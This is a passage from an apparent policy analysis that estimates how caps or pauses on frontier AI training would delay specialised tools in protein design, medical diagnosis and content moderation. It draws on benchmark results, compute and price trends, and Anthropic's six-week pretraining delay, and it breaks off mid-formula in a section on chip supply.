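AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures mainly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Books and websites contain very little of this information, so a model trained on all of them would still need the measurements.

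The weather model GraphCast has only 37 million parameters, fewer than almost any current language model. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of reconstructed weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the process using its own predictions until it has a ten-day forecast. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report that it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

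Specialised image models have also proved useful in hospitals. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in one half, as usual. In the other half, a program trained on mammograms scored the risk, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the program detected 29 percent more cancers and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists.

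All three tools have benefited somewhat from language research. AlphaFold 2, for example, relies heavily on attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input. Researchers first developed attention for translation, but the method has been public for years and does not depend on anyone training a larger language model. A compute cap would affect these tools mainly if their own training runs exceeded it, as the runs of a few large biology models would.

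#### Protein design with a general model

General models have begun to do some of this scientific work themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the 3D structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins that might stick to them. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make.

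The protein company Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023. However, the two studies used different sets of targets, and success rates depend heavily on the target. Of the 35 successful designs, 18 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Specialised design has also advanced since RFdiffusion. BindCraft, an open-source program published in 2025 that uses AlphaFold 2, had success rates from 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target.

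The second test used existing antibodies, which are easier to work with because they already bind. GPT-6 models rewrote the sequences of the target-binding loops in six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 percent) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibody drugs, 66 percent still bound.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer tests. These figures are success rates:

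| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Find how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, so OpenAI's unreleased research model scored about 16 points higher than GPT-6.2. General models are also improving from one generation to the next. When ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, up from GPT-5.6's 0.41. These results are good evidence for the objection to a cap, because a rule that stopped OpenAI at GPT-5.6 would have prevented these gains in a field far from chatbots.

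However, OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models, so the gains may come more from better training methods than from larger runs. The models may also have seen the answers to some of the computer tests in training and recalled them. GPT-6 remains weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task for which DeepMind built AlphaFold, and OpenAI still needed specialised tools to choose candidates for the laboratory. Designing something that sticks to a target is only an early step toward a drug.

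Size can help specialised protein models too. While building GPT-4b micro, a protein model for the longevity company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI found that performance improved predictably with larger models and more training data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* adds that better scores on computer-based tests are often of limited value, because they may not lead to better results in the laboratory.

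### Diagnosing difficult illnesses

Microsoft built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to diagnose patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version and the benchmark made for it, which uses 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. A third judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to lead to the right treatment.

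MAI-DxO prompts one general model to play a panel of five doctors and has no medical model of its own. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

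| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Visits and tests, per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel | 82% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels | 86% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked on only the 56 newest cases, but the models did at least as well on those as on the full set.

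In October 2026, Microsoft published a larger study in Science. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the complex cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 36 percent correctly when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22 percent when they could not. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. Blanco's *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (2026) reports that the new version ran mainly on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

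#### How much depended on the model?

The underlying model mattered more than the panel. Without the panel, o3 beat GPT-4o by 29 points. The panel added an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most. It added only 3 points to o3, which could be chance. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that results in the Science study varied strongly with the model, and that the panel helped less in emergency cases. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil also concludes that the ability comes more from the model than from the panel.

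However, a better model is not always a larger one. OpenAI trained o3, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering, and has not published the size of either model. The smaller and cheaper o4-mini, which also reasons, did well enough alone that the panel did not significantly improve its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude 4 Sonnet and the larger Claude 4 Opus, and ordered cheaper tests. Newer models don't seem to have made much difference on the complex cases either. MAI-DxO scored 83 percent with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, close to its 82 to 86 percent with o3, though Microsoft may have changed other parts of the system between the studies.

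Another medical test, HealthBench, shows the effect of size more clearly because it has results for two models from the same family. It uses 5,000 realistic conversations about health, with grading criteria written by doctors. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 and gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5. When OpenAI fine-tuned the same two models for moderation, their scores on its main moderation test differed by only 2.7 points. The larger model took almost ten times as much computing time to train, which would put it over MIRI's limit, while the smaller one would stay under. A ban at that level would therefore affect medical advice much more than moderation. But anyone can already download the larger model, which scored within about 2 points of o3 on HealthBench.

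These results also don't show how much patients would benefit. Every patient in the complex cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose illness in healthy people. The doctors were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date.

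### Finishing long projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do paid freelance work. It used 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a client would accept each agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

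Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long projects. Suppose a project has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is

pⁿ.

If a project takes 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13 percent of projects. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.5 percent it finishes 61 percent. By this simple calculation, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would require the reliability of each step to increase only slightly, from 96.4 to 99.1 percent. Few people would notice that improvement in a task with a single step, such as labelling a post. Real agents can also find and fix their own mistakes, an ability that better models tend to have.

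No specialised tool could easily replace a general model here, because each project is different and many combine writing, images and code. A cap would therefore hold back this kind of work most if further progress needs larger training runs, but it isn't certain that it does. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent, half of Fable 5.2's score, although all three were among the most capable models of 2026. Developers have also improved agents by training them on long tasks, giving them better tools and letting them work for longer, none of which requires a larger base model.

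### When does size matter?

Larger models help most when a task draws on broad knowledge, takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, and has few labelled examples. A difficult diagnosis fits this description because the illness could be almost anything, each test result changes what to ask next, and a rare disease may have only a handful of published cases. Larger models help less with sorting court decisions, because the answer is usually in the document, the model can give it in one step, and scholars have already coded thousands of examples.

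Labelled examples matter partly because they can make up for gaps in a model's general knowledge and abilities. The untuned Llama 3 70B probably did better than the 8B model because it had more knowledge of courts and interpreted the instructions more accurately. Training on a few hundred examples could give the smaller model most of what it lacked for those particular questions. This approach can't work for an illness that only ten people have had, because nobody can collect a few hundred examples of it.

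The cost of a mistake affects whether a better model is worth its price. If switching to it prevents e mistakes per item, each mistake costs L and the better model costs c more per item to run, the switch pays when

e × L > c.

Using Gemini instead of Gemma to read every Bluesky post would not be worth the cost, because it would cost about a dollar per false alarm prevented, and a human moderator can clear one for around 20 cents. Using MAI-DxO on o3 to diagnose a case costs about 15 cents. On its budget setting, the tests it orders also cost less in total than those GPT-4o orders alone, and it gets about 30 more diagnoses right in every hundred. The price of the model would be negligible for a hospital, but at 15 cents a post, Bluesky would pay over $550,000 a day.

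High volume also makes it worthwhile to build a small specialised model. Suppose a company spends $400 on 2,000 labels, and the model saves 0.9 cents per item, the cost difference between Gemini and Gemma on Bluesky. The company recovers the money after about 45,000 items, and Bluesky gets that many posts in under 20 minutes. A law firm reviewing 500 contracts a year would need 90 years at the same saving per document, so it would do better to pay for a general model. A cap could therefore matter more to small organisations with varied work than to large platforms with one repetitive task.

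Some tasks don't need a large model even though mistakes are dangerous. Missing a breast cancer can be fatal, but radiologists have a huge archive of mammograms with known outcomes, and a program trained on them already finds more cancers with less work. A general model would be more useful afterwards, when a doctor has to combine the scan with the patient's other illnesses, medicines and wishes. Many medical tools will probably include both kinds of model, so if general models stopped improving, only part of each tool would be held back.

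## How long would a restriction delay a given tool?

The delay depends mainly on whether any existing model has the ability that a tool needs. Tools that run on today's small models would not be delayed. Tools that need today's frontier models could use them as they are, though under a very low cap on training size, a cheaper version might take longer to arrive. Tools that need an ability no model has yet would face the longest delays. If governments froze the largest training runs at their present size, a large improvement would be delayed by roughly two and a half years, according to a rough calculation, but that estimate depends heavily on the pace of research.

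### A simple model

New models improve because developers use more training compute and because better methods get more out of each operation. Researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute:

E = C × M,

where C is training compute and M is the efficiency of training methods compared with today's. Once methods are three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP should produce about as good a model as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP does now. A tool becomes possible when somebody trains a model with enough effective compute for it.

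A cap limits compute, but methods can keep improving. The delay is the extra time it takes for better methods to make up for the missing compute.

This model is crude because it puts every ability on one scale. It is of little use for a tool like AlphaFold, which depended on decades of laboratory measurements. It works much better for tools built on general language models, and the objection applies most strongly to those tools.

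### Abilities that small models already have

A cap would not delay these tools at all. One example is moderation of ordinary posts in English, which Gemma 4 31B does about as well as the commercial models that Majumdar and colleagues tested. A platform that still lacks a good tool is waiting for labels, for a clear policy or for its managers to pay for the tool, and a cap would not make any of these take longer.

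The same task can fall outside this group if the standard is stricter. If a platform required catching nine in ten violations with few false alarms, neither Gemma nor Gemini would be good enough on a single reading of each post. A cap could then delay the tool, unless a second check or better instructions brought the results up to that standard.

### Abilities that only frontier models have

A company can build such a tool straight away by paying a frontier developer for access, as Microsoft did when it built its diagnostic system on OpenAI's models. If the company wants a lower price or a model it can run on its own computers, it usually has to wait no more than a year or two.

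#### How far behind are small and open models?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

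Open-weight models of any size have stayed closer to the frontier on general tests. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is often longer on particular skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, where the top score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

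In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in hacking and other cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

| Models compared with the frontier | Date of estimate | Lag |
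|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, cyber skills (AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Best open-weight models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Best open-weight models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

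These figures probably overstate how capable small and open models are. Their developers are more likely to tune them for well-known tests, as Epoch AI warns, and test questions can leak into training data. In one analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private testing, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

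A small model can also match a large one on one test and fall far short on another. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science test, in mid-2025, matching the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 59 percent, compared with Claude's 77. Its seven-month lag on GPQA Diamond would therefore be little help to someone choosing a model for medical questions.

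These lags cover only abilities that open models have already matched. The abilities they still lack could take longer, so 6 to 12 months is an optimistic guess for a company planning a tool around a new frontier ability.

#### Would a cap lengthen the wait?

A cap would delay a lower-compute model only if developing it requires a training run that the cap forbids. Matching an existing model's performance generally takes much less compute than being first to reach that performance. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, about one-eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5.

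Developers could have trained Kimi K2.5 under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but not under the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. With the treaty's limit, they would have had to wait for better methods, though perhaps not for long. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, with nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on most tests and took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just below MIRI's limit.

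Both catch-up models may owe something to larger teacher models, which would still exist under a cap.

#### Falling prices

Even if no small model catches up, the price of a given ability keeps dropping. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined the prices of language models from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three tests. They counted tokens because newer models often cost less per token but use far more of them. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

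If the price falls by a factor r each year, the wait for it to drop from p₀ to p is

t = ln(p₀/p) / ln r.

Using Gemini 3.5 Flash to read every post on Bluesky with the full policy would cost about $38,000 a day, while using Gemma would cost $5,100. If Bluesky could afford only $5,100 a day, it would have to wait 10 to 15 months at these rates to get a model as good as Gemini 3.5 Flash is now for that price.

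A training cap would somewhat slow the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly drop to better methods and the rest to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. If better methods were the only thing still lowering prices, Bluesky would wait about 22 months, a delay of 7 to 12 months. The real delay would be shorter, because a rule about training does not stop chips from getting cheaper or sellers from competing.

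The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. The price of simple moderation will probably fall at closer to the slower rate, since models that can do it are already cheap. At a factor of 1.7 a year, Bluesky would wait almost four years for the price to fall far enough, with or without a cap.

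### Abilities that no model has yet

Suppose a tool needs a model with 100 times the effective compute of today's largest. It might be a system that plans a patient's treatment over several years, or one that reliably detects a slow campaign of harassment across thousands of messages. Suppose also that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that the largest training runs grow 4.5 times. Effective compute then grows 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 times a year, and the wait is

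ln 100 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.8 years.

If a cap freezes the largest runs at their present size, only methods improve, and the wait becomes

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The delay is therefore about 2.4 years, provided the cap lasts that long. Slightly different growth rates hardly change this. If methods improve by a factor of 2.83 a year and compute grows by a factor of 4.1, as estimated in the research literature, the delay is 2.5 years.

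| Effective compute needed, relative to today's largest model | Wait without a cap | Wait with compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 times | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.6 years |

At these rates, a freeze makes every wait about 2.4 times as long, so it most delays the tools that need the largest improvements. The third column also gives the maximum delay. Even if an unrestricted developer could produce the hundredfold improvement tomorrow, the freeze would delay it by at most 4.2 years, as long as methods kept improving at the same rate.

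Nobody knows how much effective compute a particular tool needs, and that is the weakest part of the calculation. A treatment planner might need ten or ten thousand times today's level. It might instead need records that no hospital has collected, in which case the cap would make little difference.

#### A short pause

If developers resume where they stopped, a pause delays later abilities by at most the length of the pause. For example, a six-month pause would delay them by no more than six months.

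The delay would usually be shorter than the restriction because research would continue. If the largest training runs stopped growing for six months while methods kept improving at the usual rate, developers would lose only the progress that comes from more compute. If compute normally grows 4.5-fold in the time that better methods add a 3-fold gain, compute accounts for ln 4.5 / ln 13.5, or 58 percent, of progress, so later abilities would arrive about three and a half months late. Companies could make up most of that delay if they kept installing chips during the pause and then trained a model as large as they would have built anyway.

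#### A cap far below today's largest runs

Some proposals would set the limit well below today's largest training runs. If the cap were a thousand times lower, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, it would take 6.3 years (ln 1,000 / ln 3) before a newly trained model matched the best existing ones. MIRI's proposed limit is roughly this strict. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit, though the figure is speculative.

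Existing models would stay in use, so tools would not fall back to the level of six years earlier. The restriction would instead delay new abilities. A tool that needed 100 times today's effective compute would require methods 100,000 times as efficient as today's. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take 10.5 years, compared with 1.8 years without the restriction, a delay of 8.7 years.

That figure is too high if developers can get some of the same abilities by training existing models further, which MIRI's draft would permit within limits. It is too low if the draft's restrictions on research slow improvements in methods.

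### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

Every estimate so far assumes that methods improve at the same rate whether or not training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a good reason to doubt this.

One study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Researchers later looked for the source of this gain by training small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removing one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, and adding published estimates for others still gave a factor of less than 100.

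They found much of the missing gain when they compared training runs of different sizes. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for 2023, they estimated the advantage of even an early Transformer at 352 times.

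Another change, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, also saves more compute in larger runs. These two changes make up 88 percent of the gains the team could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The team concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

A cap on the size of training runs could slow progress in training methods in two ways. An existing method's advantage stops growing when training runs stop growing, so some of the apparently steady yearly progress would disappear. Researchers might also overlook an invention that helps only in runs larger than the cap allows.

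The evidence is limited because the team extrapolated from tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger, and the study covers nothing after 2023. It also leaves out the training that teaches models to reason at length, which by one estimate improves them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Small models have benefited from this training too, as in Liu and colleagues' moderation experiments.

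Even MIRI's limit is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in the study, so developers working under it would keep the full benefit of the Transformer. The effect on future inventions is less certain, especially under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would leave researchers free to test new ideas on very large models.

#### Estimates of faster progress

Other evidence suggests that a threefold improvement each year is too low. One analyst compared models released from 2023 to 2025 to find the least compute anyone had used to reach each level on a general index. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the analyst averaged the results. The analyst forecast a factor of 20 a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 200. Another team used a similar method and got a median estimate of about 10.

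Part of this speed comes from tuning models to score well on tests and from having them reason longer before they answer, which shifts computation from training to use. More importantly, these estimates measure how fast developers match an ability someone has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, because developers know it is possible and can learn from the stronger model's outputs.

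Catch-up rates are therefore the right ones for estimating when developers under a low cap could reproduce today's best models. With compute requirements falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, they could make up a thousandfold shortfall in about 1.7 to 2.5 years, compared with 6.3 years at the slower rate. The slower rate is a safer assumption for abilities that no model has.

The delay for a hundredfold improvement, with the largest runs frozen at today's size, varies widely with the rate:

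| Yearly improvement in methods without a cap | Yearly improvement under the cap | Wait without a cap | Wait under the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.8 years | 6.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 years | 11.4 years | 9.6 years |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right about future inventions, the lower rows are more realistic than the 2.4-year estimate.

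#### AI that speeds up AI research

Rates from past years may also be out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the speed-up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a graph published by OpenAI in which its models' errors in predicting text fall much faster over the past year or so. Bigger training runs and better methods could each explain some of that improvement.

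Faster research could shorten or lengthen the delay. If methods now improved ninefold a year, twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale, they would make up for frozen compute sooner, and the delay for a hundredfold improvement would fall from 2.4 years to about ten months. But that calculation assumes research moves equally fast with or without a cap. Without one, each new model might speed up research further, and the hundredfold improvement could come within months. Under a cap, researchers would keep their current AI assistants but would not get much better ones. The delay could then approach the full 2.1 years that the improvement would take under the cap at the ninefold rate.

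Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Anyone who shares that forecast should expect a lasting cap to delay progress in medicine and science more than past trends suggest. They should probably also worry more about the dangers the cap is meant to prevent.

#### Limits on research and on ability

A compute cap leaves only one source of progress unrestricted, which is better methods, and a rule that also restricted research would slow it. If the rule halted general improvements in methods, an ability that needed them would not arrive until the rule ended. Advances in particular applications, which MIRI's draft permits, could still arrive on time.

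AI companies could also shift much of their computing power away from work on more capable models, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for such work from 64 percent to 19 percent. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by one year the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A tool that depended on the results of that process might be delayed by a similar amount, while one that depended on Gemma would not be delayed.

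OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting ability itself. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A tool that needed a more capable base model than the limit allowed would have to wait until the limit ended, whether that took months or decades. Better methods would not shorten the wait, because they would only let developers reach the limit with less compute. Larsen and colleagues think developers could game the measure, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

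### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model is a real but small and voluntary example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. The current Claude models remain available. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects including alignment.

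The restriction would not delay a moderation tool that runs on a small model or a medical tool built on a current Claude model. A tool that needs the next Claude model could arrive about six weeks late. If a rival's model would work as well, the tool would have to wait only for whichever model came out first. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so many customers would wait less than six weeks.

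The later model might also be slightly better. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they become about 13 percent more efficient in six weeks. Moving so many researchers to other work could reduce that gain, but the rest of the company is still doing research.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated a median setback to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. This is much shorter than six weeks, probably because researchers can keep working with the models they already have and other companies are not waiting. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the same reason for their results from the project's forecasting model. They studied a different rule, under which a company waits before using each new model for its own AI research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait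 delayed it by 126. These delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the rule applies again to every new model.

The two-to-three-day estimate is for the delay in AI reaching a dangerous level, so it does not apply to narrower tools. Reaching that level takes a long chain of research, in which starting one model late can matter very little. A hospital that needs a particular feature of the next Claude model has to wait for the release, because it cannot use the research done in the meantime. The hospital would be delayed by far more than two to three days, and a platform that runs Gemma by less.

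The estimate also doesn't apply to a permanent cap on every developer, which would leave no rivals to fill the gap and would prevent the larger run that Anthropic plans for January. Multiplying two or three days by the number of six-week periods in a ten-year cap would give a delay of about 170 to 260 days, far less than the several years that the calculation for a low cap suggests.

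## Would money, chips and staff move to narrower tools or away from them?

The estimates of delay so far assume that a restriction would leave the makers of narrower tools with the same money, chips and staff as before. They might get more, because frontier developers now take a large share of all three, or less, because investors pay for much of the equipment in the hope of general AI. Most likely, they would gain at first, but the gain would fade if the restriction lasted for years. When governments restricted parts of biology in the past, most related research carried on, though badly written orders stopped some of it for a time.

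### How a pause could speed up narrower tools

Frontier developers spend heavily on making their models better at AI research and long programming projects. They buy or build training data and practice tasks for this, which takes up the time of researchers who could be designing tasks in chemistry. A pause that covered only self-improving AI would end this spending but let the companies sell anything else, so they would have good reason to move data budgets, chips and staff to fields such as biology and materials science.

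A large amount of compute could move. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used enough compute on Grok 4 to train the protein model ESM3 about 450 times. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a slowdown, a company cuts the share of its compute going to more capable models from 64 to 19 percent. If it gave a tenth of the freed compute to science, science would get 4.5 percent of the company's total.

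Specialisation might add to the gain. A developer that spent a frontier-sized budget entirely on biology data and compute might get a model 10 to 100 times better at biology than a general model of the same cost. That range is a guess, not an experimental result, and it's unclear what "10 times better" would mean. If it means 10 times the effective compute, and better methods multiply effective compute by three each year, a tenfold gain would equal about two years of research and a hundredfold gain about four.

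The guess depends on skills transferring poorly between fields, so that training on law or computer code adds little to a model's ability in biology. The evidence is mixed. Lang1 beat much larger general models at predictions about hospital patients, but GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT on financial questions, and the GPT-6 models can design proteins. None of these comparisons gave the general and specialised models equal budgets, so none tests the guess directly.

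How well skills transfer between fields also affects safety. If they transfer poorly, a huge biology model is unlikely to become good at AI research, and governments could allow it with less worry. If they transfer well, there is less to gain from specialising, and the biology model is more likely to be able to improve AI.

Even if the premise is right, the speed-up would be temporary. General models would improve more slowly under the pause, so tools that depend on them would eventually be worse than they would have been without it. How soon that happens depends partly on what the companies would otherwise have done with their chips. If they would have used nearly all of them for AI that improves AI, and outbid everyone else for more, hospitals and universities could have struggled to get computing at any price. In that case, a pause might leave these institutions better off for several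 years.

### Does frontier work crowd out narrower work?

Meta's protein researchers are the best-known example. In late 2022 they released ESMFold, a program that used a language model to predict protein structures 60 times faster than AlphaFold. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* cites a Financial Times report that Meta laid off the team of about a dozen in spring 2023. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, dates the closure to August, during a "year of efficiency" in which Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs. Meta might have made this cut even without an interest in chatbots, so the case is only partial evidence that chatbots crowd out narrower tools.

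The team's work also continued. Its former leader, Alexander Rives, founded EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3 and had raised $142 million by June 2024. Biohub, a non-profit that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started, later recruited EvolutionaryScale's team, resuming research that Zuckerberg's company had dropped. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), Biohub has since released new open-source models, one of which designed proteins that bound to five disease targets in the laboratory. Investors' excitement about AI in general probably made the $142 million easier to raise, which suggests that frontier AI can also bring money to narrower tools.

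Google DeepMind has broken up its AlphaFold team too. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, and other members moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery company. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* gives reasons to doubt that this was crowding out. Many of the moves were more than a year old, and AlphaFold had largely solved the problem DeepMind set for it. John Moult, co-founder of the contest where AlphaFold proved itself, expects no serious harm because other groups now do the same work.

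AlphaFold also shows why resources freed by a cap on frontier models might not go to science. Giving the program away brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and reportedly caused friction inside the company. A cap would not make a free scientific tool more profitable. Researchers who left frontier work would not all go into medicine, either. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment.

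Content moderation has a similar problem, since it earns no direct revenue and moderation teams rarely get priority access to their company's chips. A cap that left some chips idle would help these teams only if managers gave them the spare capacity.

### Would a cap shrink the supply that everyone shares?

Investors finance data centres and new chips because they expect general AI to earn enormous profits. Makers of narrower tools rent the same chips, and many start from base models that frontier developers give away. If investors stopped expecting those profits because of a cap on training, they might fund far fewer data centres and chips, leaving a smaller supply for everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

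Chips could become more expensive to supply because their makers have large fixed costs. If a company spends F on designing a chip, sells Q of them and pays v to make each one, it has to charge at least

v + F/Q

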